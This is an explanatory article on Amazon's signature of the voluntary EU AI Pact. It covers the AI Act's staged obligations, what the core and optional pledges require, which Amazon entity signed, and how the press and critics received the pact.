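# Amazon's Signature of the EU AI Pact

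## What the AI Pact is and how Amazon came to sign it

The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme in which companies promise the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to start preparing for the EU's AI Act before its obligations apply to them. The Commission announced the first signatories on 25 September 2024 in *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges*. The press release did not name them but linked to a list that included Amazon. Kroet reported Amazon's signature for Euronews the same day in *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories*.

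Every signatory makes three core commitments: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to map the AI systems that the Act would probably class as high-risk, and to promote AI literacy so that staff can use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Signatories may add optional pledges, and more than half of the first group did. The core commitments and optional pledges are not legally binding.

### The law behind the pact

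The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies more rules to AI systems that pose more risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies behind them must meet strict requirements on matters like risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A system counts as high-risk either because of its area of use, such as screening job applicants, or because it has a safety role in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Some lower-risk systems have only transparency duties. For example, chatbot users must be told they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Most other AI software has almost no new duties. According to Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact*, fines can reach 7% of a company's global annual turnover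 for a banned practice and 3% for violations of other obligations.

A company's obligations also depend on whether it is a provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it to others, or a deployer, which uses one professionally. Many large firms are both, and in July 2023 Amazon described itself as "one of the world's leading developers and deployers of AI tools and services".

The pact largely excludes general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products like ChatGPT. The Act covers these models in their own chapter. In a footnote to the pledges, the EU AI Office (2024), the Commission body that runs the scheme, told companies to leave such models out of their commitments because separate codes of practice would mostly deal with them. Amazon could therefore make pledges about products built on its Titan models, but not about the models themselves.

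The Act's duties arrive in stages. On the day Amazon signed, the timetable in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a copy of the relevant provision, ran as follows:

- 2 February 2025: the bans, and the Act's general provisions, which include a duty on AI literacy.
- 2 August 2025: the rules for general-purpose models and the governance rules.
- 2 August 2026: most of the rest, including the duties for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use.
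- 2 August 2027: the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Press accounts from the time are a little loose on this. Kroet gave three years for high-risk systems in general, which was right only for the last group. The Commission itself wrote in its press release that some provisions were "already fully applicable", although Article 113 contains no date of application earlier than February 2025. (The EU has since moved the duties for hiring tools and similar systems to December 2027, as the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows.)

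In September 2024 the EU's AI Act was in force, but very little of it could be enforced yet. Inside Privacy (2024), a blog of the law firm Covington, described the pact as the Commission's way of addressing that gap. In recital 178, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the Act itself encourages providers of high-risk systems to start complying voluntarily during the transition.

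The time between pledge and legal duty varied. A company that promised AI literacy in September 2024 was a little over four months ahead of a legal duty on the same subject, while one that promised to map its high-risk systems was almost two years ahead of the main high-risk rules. If the pact was going to change companies' behaviour well before the law did, the mapping pledge was more likely to do so.

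### Two pillars

The scheme has two parts, and "joining the AI Pact" can mean either of them.

Pillar I is a network whose members don't have to make any commitments. On its page about the pact, the European Commission describes the network as open to all stakeholders, including companies, non-profit organisations, academics and civil servants. Members attend webinars in which the AI Office explains the Act, and they can share their own internal policies and practices, which the AI Office may publish with their consent. The AI Office also learns where organisations are struggling.

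Amazon signed Pillar II, which is for companies of any size that provide or deploy AI systems. Companies that join make pledges, which the Commission calls "declarations of engagement". These are supposed to contain concrete actions, already underway or planned, with a timeline. A company can sign the three core commitments first and add others later, and it can join even if it has no high-risk system on the EU market. It agrees to let the AI Office publish its commitments and to report on the outcome twelve months after publication. Companies can sign the pledges until the Act fully applies.

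In exchange, the Commission offers companies help with preparation (building internal processes, training staff, assessing their own systems) and a good deal of publicity. On its page about the pact, it cites "increasing the visibility and credibility" of a company's safeguards. The original call for participants, in the European Commission's *AI Pact*, went further, offering a "first-mover advantage". Signing brings no legal benefit, since it neither counts as proof of compliance with the Act nor protects a company from fines.

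Signatories also gained a way to influence the law, though this benefit became visible only later. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) says that feedback from pact members, including on their compliance costs, contributed to the Commission's proposals for amending the AI Act. For a large company with an interest in how the law turns out, that channel may well be more valuable than the publicity, though nothing public shows what use Amazon made of it.

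### From a meeting with Google to the signing

The idea for the pact came out of a meeting in Brussels in May 2023 between Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. ChatGPT had been out for half a year, and the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act. Breton said the two had agreed that "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable" (Liboreiro, 2023, *'We can't afford to wait'*). He wanted "all major" companies in the field to take part, European or not. He told a parliamentary committee that he had in mind an interim rulebook with the broad outlines of the Act, such as the labelling of AI systems. The details were unclear, and Liboreiro wrote that a voluntary pact would inevitably have limited reach.

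Breton had talked about protecting the public until the law arrived. When the Commission issued its call for interest in November 2023, it put more emphasis on helping companies prepare. The call mentions the rapid spread of generative AI and the need for "further urgent actions", but its first sentence is about supporting companies "in planning ahead". Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023) places the launch at the fourth European AI Alliance Assembly, a Commission forum on AI policy. The Commission planned to gather the interested parties in the first half of 2024, collect ideas for pledges, and invite "frontrunner" organisations to publish theirs once the Act had been adopted.

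On 6 May 2024, the Commission published more details and urged organisations to act early on critical parts of the Act to curb misuse of AI before the European elections that June. According to Inside Privacy's summary from that month, companies would report on their progress "on a regular basis", but the final text calls for a report after twelve months.

On 8 July 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* that more urgent work had delayed the pact. The Commission had planned workshops in June and July to discuss a first draft of the pledges with potential signatories, but had moved them to the autumn without fixing a date.

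The delay was short. The Commission published a draft on 22 July, two weeks after that report. According to Privacy World's *The EU Commission's Draft AI Pact* (2024), comments were due by 21 August, a consolidated draft was to be ready for a workshop on 4 September, and the first companies were to sign by October. The draft already had the three core commitments, in much the same form that companies later signed, and separate lists of pledges for developers and deployers. The signing came about nine weeks after the first public draft, with August in between. That is quick for a text that a company of Amazon's size has to clear internally, and it suggests that signatories did not consider the pledges especially risky.

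Breton resigned on 16 September after a clash with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, according to DW's *French EU commissioner quits after clash with von der Leyen* (2024). He had been one of the main champions of the AI Act, and Stieffatre's *EU tech ecosystem in limbo after Thierry Breton's surprise resignation* reported that several industry associations were withholding comment until they knew who would get which portfolio in the next Commission. Nine days after he resigned, the Commission gathered company representatives in Brussels to celebrate the pact's first signatures. heise online's *Preparing for AI Act* called the pact Breton's flagship project and said it was unclear whether the new Commission would care much about it.

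The scheme survived him and grew, but the published figures count different things. Over 550 organisations answered the call of November 2023. By 1 August 2024 the number was about 700, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Kroet's *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law*. These were non-binding expressions of interest. Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* gives 115 signatories at launch, and Silicon Republic gives 116. The difference is probably due to the Commission still adding names at the time. There was roughly one initial signatory for every six organisations that had shown interest, although some of those organisations may not have been companies that could sign.

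The number of signatories then rose to more than 130 by November 2024, when the software company SAS joined. An April 2025 version of the Commission's Swedish-language page, *AI-pakten*, put it at about 200. In December 2025 the Commission reported more than 230 signatories and 3,265 companies and organisations in the pact as a whole, so only about 7% of participants had made pledges.

### Amazon's name on the list

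In August 2024, before the pact opened for signature, Cisco's head of EU AI policy told Kroet that the company was "looking into signing up", and IBM's head of EU policy called the pact's aim a good idea. No similar remark by Amazon is known, and there is no public account of when it joined the talks or whether it commented on the draft.

No statement by Amazon from the day of the signing has turned up. OpenAI and Snap gave quotes to Euronews, and Salesforce gave one for Capacity's *Tech giants join 100+ companies signing voluntary EU AI Pact* (2024), which mentions Amazon only as a signatory. Amazon's press releases from around that time cover topics such as the dates of a Prime sale and a chip-manufacturing agreement with Intel. Sara Duffer later mentioned the pact in a post for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the group's cloud computing business, listing being "among the first signatories"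 as one of the ways AWS builds trust in AI. AWS News' *Building trust in AI* (2025) dates that post to 19 June 2025, almost nine months after the signing.

Amazon's silence is a little odd, because it had commented publicly on earlier pledges of this kind. In July 2023 it published a statement welcoming the voluntary commitments that the White House had agreed with leading AI companies, which covered adversarial testing and the marking of AI-generated audio and images. In May 2024 it joined 15 other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the model's severe risks below a set threshold. AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* carried a supportive quote from Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky.

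The Commission's list gives the signatory as "Amazon (Amazon Europe Core)", which leaves some question about who exactly signed. *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact*, from the research institute IRIA, reproduces the list from the launch with the same entry. Amazon Europe Core is a Luxembourg subsidiary that Amazon (2024), in a risk assessment of its EU store, described as the technical service provider operating the store's websites, tools and data infrastructure. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026), a filing under the EU's competition rules for large online platforms, adds that Amazon Europe Core and its subsidiaries provide Amazon's European advertising services.

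AWS is a different part of the group. Amazon names a separate company, AWS EMEA Sarl, in an article about its European taxes. Yet AWS claimed the signature in 2025. The bracketed name may record only which subsidiary handled the paperwork, with the pledge meant for the whole group, and Duffer's post fits that reading. On a narrower reading, the pledge applies only to the company that runs the shop's websites and the advertising. The difference matters in practice because AWS sells AI services such as Amazon Bedrock to other businesses, so mapping high-risk systems would be a much smaller job if AWS were left out.

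## What Amazon pledged, clause by clause

The pledges that the EU AI Office (2024) drafted fit on about three pages. They consist of three core commitments followed by seventeen optional ones, ten for companies that develop AI systems and seven for companies that deploy them. Nobody outside Amazon and the Commission can tell whether Amazon chose any of the optional ones.

### The qualifiers

Signatories agree "to make best efforts to meet or contribute to" the core commitments, and much depends on those few words.

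Because each commitment is subject to "best efforts", signatories promise only to try. A company that worked hard on an AI governance strategy and still had none a year later would have kept its word. In a commercial contract, a court can decide whether a party's efforts were good enough, but these pledges have no legal force, so in practice each signatory judges its own efforts.

The phrase "contribute to" accommodates companies that can't fulfil a commitment alone because of their position in the AI value chain. For example, a firm that supplies one component of a hiring tool doesn't control how recruiters use it. Amazon has more latitude under this wording than most signatories because it builds AI systems, uses them, and rents out the cloud services on which other companies build theirs. When a cloud customer builds the system, Amazon could plausibly count published guidance as its contribution.

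The phrase "to the extent feasible" qualifies all seventeen optional commitments and the commitment to map high-risk systems. The optional commitments also apply only "where relevant in light of future obligations", so a company that expects no legal duty for a particular system can leave that system out.

Each pledge runs from the day a company submits it until "the entry into application of the relevant provisions of the AI Act", when the matching part of the law begins to apply. That end date is clear for AI literacy, which has its own article, but less clear for the governance strategy, which matches no single article. When the EU postpones a duty, as it has done for hiring tools, the corresponding pledge lasts longer.

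The text that companies signed has no timeline, although the Commission describes the pledges as concrete actions with one. Any dates would have to be in papers that a company submitted separately, and Amazon's are not public.

### The three core commitments

The first pledge is to have a strategy for governing AI, with two aims: spreading the use of AI within the company and working towards compliance with the Act. The first aim is odd in a pledge about preparing for regulation, and Amazon would presumably have wanted to use more AI anyway. No article of the Act requires a governance strategy as such. The nearest duties are in Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and Article 26, which requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use such systems as instructed. To fulfil the pledge, a company would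 probably write an internal policy that sets out who approves new AI systems and who is responsible for their compliance. The pledge doesn't specify what the strategy must contain or require its publication, so an outsider can't tell how detailed it is.

The mapping commitment covers every AI system that a company supplies or uses in "areas that would be considered high-risk". The European Commission's page about the pact shortens this to systems "likely to be categorised as high-risk". The pledge's own wording also covers some systems in a high-risk area that escape the classification because they do only minor work there. However, a company could argue that the pledge excludes systems that are high-risk because of their safety role in a regulated product, since "areas" does not clearly describe them.

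The Act contains no general duty to draw up such a map, but companies need one to comply with the high-risk rules, because they have to know which of their systems those rules cover. The map would list each system's purpose, its area of use and the company's role. The pledge sets no deadline for it. A signatory doesn't have to let anyone outside the company see or check the map, or do anything about the systems it lists.

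AI literacy is the commitment closest to the law. Signatories promise to "promote awareness and AI literacy" among staff and others who deal with AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. They also promise to consider people's knowledge and training, the context of use, and whoever the systems affect. Article 4 of the Act lists much the same factors, but when Amazon signed, the article went further than the pledge by requiring companies to ensure literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which grew out of a Commission proposal called the Digital Omnibus, brought the law closer to the pledge. It replaced that duty with one to "support the development of AI literacy" and added that companies need not guarantee any particular level. To show that it had met either commitment, a company would point to courses suited to different jobs and perhaps attendance figures.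 The pledge requires no set hours of training and no test.

The Commission's summary of the literacy commitment ends with "ensuring ethical and responsible AI development", but nothing in the pledge text corresponds to this phrase.

### A hypothetical example: ranking job applicants

Suppose Amazon has a tool that scores the CVs of people applying for warehouse jobs in the EU and gives recruiters a ranked list. This invented example shows how much the mapping commitment involves.

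Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas because AI systems used there may have an "appreciable impact" on people's career prospects and livelihoods, and on workers' rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Recital 57*. Amazon couldn't avoid the classification just because a human makes the final choice. In its published examples for employment, the European Commission treats a ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way, saying the classification depends on whether the system materially influences the decision. The Act exempts some systems that have no such influence, but never one that profiles individuals, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the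 Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The Commission exempts some recruitment software from the high-risk category, including programs that schedule interviews or sort CVs into a searchable database. Similar warehouse tools can also be classified differently. A scheduler that gives the best shifts to workers with good punctuality and ratings is high-risk, but a system that tracks parcels and alerts an employee when one strays from its route is not, because it doesn't evaluate workers. The Commission published its draft guidelines only on 19 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, so companies that signed in 2024 had to make these distinctions without much official help.

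If Amazon uses the ranking tool for its own hiring, the mapping would record the tool's purpose, the area (employment) and Amazon's role. Amazon would be a deployer whether it bought the tool or developed it in-house. If it developed the tool, it would also be a provider, because the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name.

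That entry would fulfil the mapping commitment. Recruiters could keep using the tool as before. Amazon wouldn't have to check whether it ranks women or disabled applicants lower, the Commission's own example of harm, or tell applicants that software had scored them. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer must assign competent people to oversee such a tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the people the tool helps to judge. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

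If a private company's high-risk system was already in use before the high-risk rules start, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Amazon could therefore list a ranking tool in its inventory for years without ever becoming subject to the legal duties that the inventory was supposed to prepare it for.

If Amazon sold the tool to other employers, it would become a provider in the full sense and would later face the Act's heavier duties, such as managing risks and documenting how the system works. The mapping commitment would still require only one entry for the tool. Amazon wouldn't have to tell its customers that it had put the tool in a high-risk area, although they would want to know that for their own mapping.

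The cloud business raises a more awkward case when a customer builds its own ranking tool with Amazon's AI services. In June 2025, AWS told customers on AWS News that they "remain responsible for assessing" how their use of AWS services falls under the Act. On that view, the tool belongs in the customer's mapping, not Amazon's, and Amazon may not know it exists. Article 25, however, will require the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the tools or services inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

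### The seventeen optional commitments

Most of the optional commitments anticipate duties that the Act imposes on high-risk systems or on AI-generated content.

| Purpose | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify foreseeable risks throughout a system's life; adopt policies to mitigate them | Map the risks to the fundamental rights of people affected |
| Data and records | Adopt policies for good training and testing data; build in logging | None |
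| Instructions | Tell deployers how to use a system and what its limits are | None |
| Human oversight | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems |
| Contact with AI | Design systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Make sure that people learn this |
| AI-generated content | Mark it by technical means; give deployers a way to label deepfakes; give them a way to label text on public matters | Label deepfakes and other generated media; label text on public matters |
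| Decisions and work | None | Explain adverse decisions; inform workers and their representatives |

For a retailer, the commitments on generated content are the most interesting. Developers promise to make AI output detectable, for example with watermarks or metadata, and this covers a product description as much as a picture. The deployers' promise to label text is much narrower. It concerns text that informs the public "on matters of public interest", which a description of a kettle is not, and it lapses if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Pictures are another matter. In a footnote, the AI Office defines deepfakes to include realistic images of existing objects and places that would falsely appear authentic. An AI-generated photograph of a real sofa in a room where it never stood could arguably qualify. (The corresponding legal duty on providers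 to mark AI output has now caught up with older systems too: those on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.)

Developers and deployers both promise to "implement concrete measures" for human oversight. That sounds firmer than most of the list, but the text doesn't specify any measures. Article 26 is more exact, requiring the people who oversee a system to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight by a recruiter who clicks through ranked lists with no time to read the CVs might satisfy the pledge, but it probably wouldn't satisfy the law.

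The commitment on adverse decisions goes further than the Act in one respect. Deployers promise to give people "clear and meaningful explanations" when an AI system has prepared, recommended or taken a decision about them that harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that Article 86 gives affected people a right to receive such an explanation. Under the pledge, the company would offer the explanation without being asked, so a rejected warehouse applicant could benefit without knowing about the right. But the Act is stronger on who decides that a decision was harmful. Article 86 covers effects that the affected people themselves "consider" adverse. The pledge has no such wording, which leaves the assessment to the company.

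The last item on the deployers' list would matter most in Amazon's warehouses. A company that takes it on commits to informing affected workers and their representatives when it deploys relevant AI systems at work. Article 26 requires employers to do this before they start using a high-risk system, whereas the pledge's wording is only "when deploying". Neither gives workers a say, but any existing duty to consult staff under EU or national law continues to apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*. In countries with strong consultation rights, this pledge might therefore have added little to Amazon's existing obligations to its employees.

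### What Amazon chose, and what it had to report

No public record shows which of the seventeen commitments Amazon made, if any. Signatories consent in the text's closing clause to the AI Office publishing "the commitments they intend to meet", but the Commission's list gives only company names. AWS mentions the signature in its 2025 post but names no commitments. Signatories may also tell the public "in general terms" how they will carry out their pledges, but no such statement from Amazon has turned up.

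The Commission's figure of "over half" describes a group of more than 230 companies, so it doesn't show whether Amazon took on any of the seventeen additional pledges. It is also a little unclear what the Commission counts. Its *AI Pact pledgers achievements* lists contributing to a repository of AI literacy practices among the ways more than 50% of signatories "went beyond" the core pledges, but that is not one of the seventeen. Amazon's silence about the additional pledges is weak evidence that it took on few or none of them, but it has said almost nothing about the core commitments either.

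The closing clause also requires Amazon to report "on the outcome of the implementation" after twelve months. It provides no template, does not require evidence, and does not say whether the report will be public. Amazon's AI literacy pledge ended in February 2025, when Article 4 began to apply, so any report on it would describe a pledge that had expired months earlier.

### Why general-purpose models are missing

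The pledges treat a model and the systems built on it differently, because the footnote leaves general-purpose models to codes of practice. If the hypothetical ranking tool ran on one of Amazon's own language models, the tool would belong in the mapping, but no pledge would cover the model's training data or its potential for dangerous misuse. Watermarking is hard to classify because the optional commitment applies to generative AI systems, but developers sometimes build the watermark into the way the model produces its output.

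The pact offered almost nothing to reassure people worried chiefly about the most capable AI models, and the code that was supposed to fill this gap did not exist when Amazon signed. The Commission released the code in July 2025, and Amazon signed that too. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In the ten months between Amazon signing the pact and the code's release, the company's main voluntary promises about the models themselves were the ones it had made to the White House and in Seoul.

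### Which Amazon made the promise

Amazon Europe Core, the subsidiary on the Commission's list, supplies the technology for Amazon's European store. According to Amazon's *EU DSA Risk Assessment Report* (2024), a different subsidiary, which the report calls AEU, operates the store and sells Amazon's own goods there. Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2024) lists Amazon Europe Core as one of four companies, together called "Amazon Europe", that are legally responsible for personal data from Amazon's shopping sites and related services. Amazon Europe Core is therefore a sensible signatory for a pledge about the store's AI. AWS EMEA Sarl, which runs European branches of Amazon's cloud business, is not one of the four companies.

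Nothing public shows that the pledge covers AWS. Even the body of Duffer's 2025 post for AWS names "Amazon" as the signatory. The pledge refers throughout to "organisations" without specifying whether that means a single company or a whole group.

Other entries on the list don't resolve this. Google and Microsoft appear under their group names alone. The accounting network PwC appears twice, once as a German company and once as an Italian one, which suggests that some entries stand for a single legal entity. Only Amazon's entry gives a group name with a subsidiary in brackets.

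The group-wide reading is probably better, since AWS advertises the signature to its own customers, which would be embarrassing if the signature didn't cover AWS. On the narrow reading, though, the ranking tool from the example would enter Amazon's mapping only if Amazon Europe Core itself used or supplied it. The mapping would omit a tool that AWS sold to other employers, or one that another Amazon company bought to hire its warehouse staff.

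## How the pact was received

Press coverage of the signing in September 2024 was mostly about companies that hadn't signed. Several headlines named Amazon, but the articles mentioned it only in a list. The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* names Amazon next to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but is mostly about the companies that didn't sign. *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* (Morucci, 2024) doesn't mention Amazon, and neither does the trade publication CIO Dive, which names six other AI vendors that signed. None of these articles quotes a trade union, a member of the European Parliament or a campaign group on Amazon's decision.

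Journalists also disagreed about what kind of AI company Amazon was. heise online placed it among large AI users and IT service providers, apart from firms such as Google and OpenAI that develop their own language models. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google among over 100 companies* called it a major AI firm. heise's grouping is incomplete because Amazon had its own models, but it matches what Amazon could pledge, since the pact mostly excludes general-purpose models.

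Some coverage overstated what signatories had promised. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) reported that they would have to prohibit biometric systems that sort people by race or political belief, and respect copyright in their training data. The pledges contain neither requirement. The first is one of the AI Act's bans, which apply to companies whether or not they signed the pact.

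### The companies that stayed out

The most common criticism was that important companies had not signed, including Apple, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. The Independent also named TikTok as missing, Bustamante named X, and ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU's AI Pact* (2024) named Nvidia and Spotify.

Meta announced the day before the signing that it would not immediately join the pact, according to Reuters' *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law* (2024). Its spokesperson said the company was "focussing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time" and might join later. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Spurns EU's Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* (2024) adds that Meta wanted to prioritize that work.

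This explanation is a little odd, because the core commitments are largely compliance work. A company preparing for the Act has to identify its high-risk systems anyway. Signing would have added a public promise and a report to the Commission after a year, which doesn't sound like much of a burden for Meta. The longer version of the statement in The Independent suggests another motive. Meta warned there that the EU could "miss out on this once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of innovation and competition. Meta was campaigning against what it considered fragmented European regulation, and celebrating early compliance would have fitted badly with that campaign.

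AppleInsider's *Apple, Meta ignore EU artificial intelligence regulatory initiative for now* says that Apple had given no reason for staying out of the pact. Neowin's *Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact*, which relays a Politico report, says that Apple was working directly with the EU authorities.

The Decoder speculated that Apple and Meta might not want to subject their systems to high-risk rules or disclose their data. Signing would have done neither, because the Act determines which systems are high-risk and the pledges don't require anyone to disclose training data. Neowin suggested that companies that didn't sign risked delayed product launches or tougher oversight, but signing brings no legal advantage. Apple and Meta did have products on hold in Europe, but because of other laws. Apple was withholding its Apple Intelligence features over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition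 rules for large platforms, and Meta had paused its AI assistant after the Irish data protection authority objected to its use of people's data for training.

Morucci overstated the effect of the absences in writing that they did "not bode well for the effectiveness of European standards". The Act binds Meta and Apple as much as it binds Amazon, as Morucci acknowledges at the end of the article. The absences did more damage to the pact itself, which Breton had wanted all the major companies to join. The pact was meant as a stopgap until the law applied, and it achieves less when large developers stay out. Gao and Li report in *Apple, Meta yet to sign on EU's AI Pact* that commentators saw a "rocky start".

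The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the pact was voluntary and that more companies would sign in time. "These are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions," Bustamante quotes him as saying. More companies did sign, and the total had doubled by December 2025. But in July 2026, the list on the Commission's page still included none of the eight absentees named above, the companies critics had in mind. The page gave the same total as in December, when the Commission had said that new signatories were joining every week, so either growth had slowed or nobody had updated the figure.

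A more sympathetic explanation is that the pact contained little for companies that mainly supply models to sign. For a firm like Anthropic or Mistral, it would not have covered the part of the business that regulators cared about most.

The pact's exclusion of AI models made it easier to stay out, but it doesn't explain which companies did, because similar companies signed. These included OpenAI and two smaller developers of language models, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. They had enough to sign because every company with staff can promise AI literacy and a governance strategy, and a chatbot is an AI system even though the model inside it falls outside the pact. Anthropic and Mistral, which did not sign, had chatbots too. The exclusion is an even weaker explanation for Meta, which was trying to bring an AI assistant to Europe, and it hardly applies to Apple.

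Hostility to the Act partly explains which companies did not sign. ETCentric quotes TechCrunch's description of Mistral as one of the law's "fiercest critics", and Meta's complaints were well known. But critics such as OpenAI and SAP did sign. Heise recalled with some surprise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned loudly in 2023 that the Act would overregulate. According to Capacity, SAP had recently joined Meta, Ericsson and Spotify in calling for changes to EU rules on the use of data; the other three are not on the Commission's list. A signature, including Amazon's, is therefore weak evidence of whether a company likes the law.

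### Whether the pledges became weaker

On the day of the signing, Bertuzzi, who had reported on the pact's delay in July, described the pledges as diluted. That is a more serious criticism than that a few companies had not signed, because it concerns what Amazon and the others agreed to.

The obvious test is to compare the July draft with the final text. The draft itself is no longer easy to find, but Privacy World (2024), a law firm's blog, summarised it at the time. The three core commitments compare as follows:

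| Commitment | July draft, in Privacy World's summary | Final text, September |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A strategy to foster the uptake of AI | The same, plus work towards future compliance with the Act |
| Mapping | Systems "developed or used" in high-risk areas | Systems "provided or deployed" in those areas, "to the extent feasible" |
| AI literacy | Staff and others who deal with "the deployment of AI systems" | Staff and others who deal with "AI systems" |

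Taken literally, two of these changes strengthen the pledges. The governance strategy is now linked to the law, and the literacy commitment now covers people who work on AI systems before deployment. The mapping commitment is weaker, because "to the extent feasible" lets companies say that mapping wasn't feasible. "Provided" may also be narrower than "developed", since a company can develop a system without supplying it to anyone.

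But a law firm's summary is weak evidence for that. It paraphrases for busy clients and may have dropped the qualifiers. The European Commission's own press release in September omits "to the extent feasible" from the mapping commitment, even though the phrase is in the signed text. Paraphrasing could explain all the differences in the table.

On 1 August, a Commission spokesperson told Kroet that the September workshop would discuss a new draft "with a broader scope of commitments". That sounds like the opposite of dilution, although a longer list isn't necessarily more demanding when companies can choose from it. The Commission also says on its page that the final version "reflects the input received from stakeholders" in the pact's network. That network included the companies about to sign, which had an interest in softer wording, but it was also open to non-profit organisations and academics.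 The Commission doesn't say which comments it adopted.

The argument that the pact was diluted is much stronger when the final text is compared with earlier plans. Inside Privacy's *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact* (May 2024) described a scheme in which participants would give "specific details" of their current or planned work to meet the Act's requirements. The final text only invites companies to describe their plans "in general terms", and it provides for a single report instead of regular ones. In July, Privacy World expected the Commission to create "templates and monitoring schemes" for the pledges, but the signed text includes neither. Breton had wanted labelling in his interim rulebook, but it became optional.

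The scheme became less demanding between its announcement and the signing, mainly because companies had to disclose less, and less often. It is unproven whether the AI Office also softened the commitments themselves after July. For Amazon, the loss of detailed, regular reporting probably mattered more than any rewording of the core commitments, because it is the main reason outsiders can't tell what the company did about them.

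### A promise without penalties

Even a stronger text would have faced the objection that a voluntary promise adds little to a law that is coming anyway. Gao and Li report that the pact's non-binding nature raised doubts about its effectiveness. ETCentric quotes TechCrunch's remark that signatories could "pick and mix" the additional pledges. *Conformitate timpurie și angajamente proactive* (Wilhelm and Bellon, 2024), a guide for a European confederation of data protection officers, is more neutral. It lists no legal benefits of signing, but it does list a public mention on the Commission's website, invitations to prominent EU events and perhaps a competitive advantage.

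A public promise can still have some force if breaking it is embarrassing, but outsiders need to know what the company promised and what it did. The Commission's list contains only names, so outsiders don't know what a company promised beyond the core commitments. Wilhelm and Bellon say that a company's report after twelve months should cover its actions, successes, difficulties and plans. A company could write something under each of those headings without revealing whether its map of high-risk systems was complete.

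According to Morucci, the Commission answered critics mainly by saying that the pact helps companies plan work they will have to do anyway. This concedes part of the objection, since signatories promise little that the law won't later require, but starting early can help a lot. CIO Dive reports that the consumer goods company Unilever developed its process for checking AI systems over several years, and its chief privacy officer said that it was in a "really good place" but still had more to do. A company that waited until the high-risk rules applied to start similar work would have been years late.

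Unilever also supports the other side of the argument, because it isn't a signatory and started preparing before the pact existed, for its own reasons. Large companies such as Amazon, which have legal departments and a lot to lose from fines, may not need a pledge to make them prepare. The pact could plausibly make more difference to a small firm that would otherwise have delayed.

The Commission also argued that companies would learn from each other and from the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year*, seven webinars had drawn more than 36,000 views by December 2025 and had helped to shape the Commission's information platform and help desk for the Act. But the webinars were open to everyone, including organisations that had made no pledges. Wilhelm and Bellon counted over 1,000 members of the open network in November 2024. Signatories also had their own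 workshops, but their value is harder to judge from outside. Amazon could have had most of the visible benefit of shared practice through the network, without signing.

heise offered a more cynical reason for joining such schemes: companies often hope to avoid stricter rules and sanctions. In this case the timing was wrong for that, at least as far as the Act itself was concerned, because the EU had already adopted it. Guidelines, standards and later amendments were still open, however, so a wish to influence those may have drawn some companies in.

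The signatories' public reasons for joining do little to answer the objection. OpenAI told Kroet that it was "proud to support the Pact's core priorities, which align with our mission". Snap signed because "our values and ongoing efforts are fundamentally aligned" with the Act's objective, and Salesforce told Capacity that it wanted to "reinforce our commitment to AI governance". All three companies presented the pledges as a description of what they already believed or did, and none mentioned anything it would start doing, or do sooner, because of the pact. Press statements are rarely that specific, so this doesn't prove that nothing changed. Cisco had given a more practical reason in August, when its head of EU AI policy called the pact "a valuable tool" for helping companies understand their obligations.

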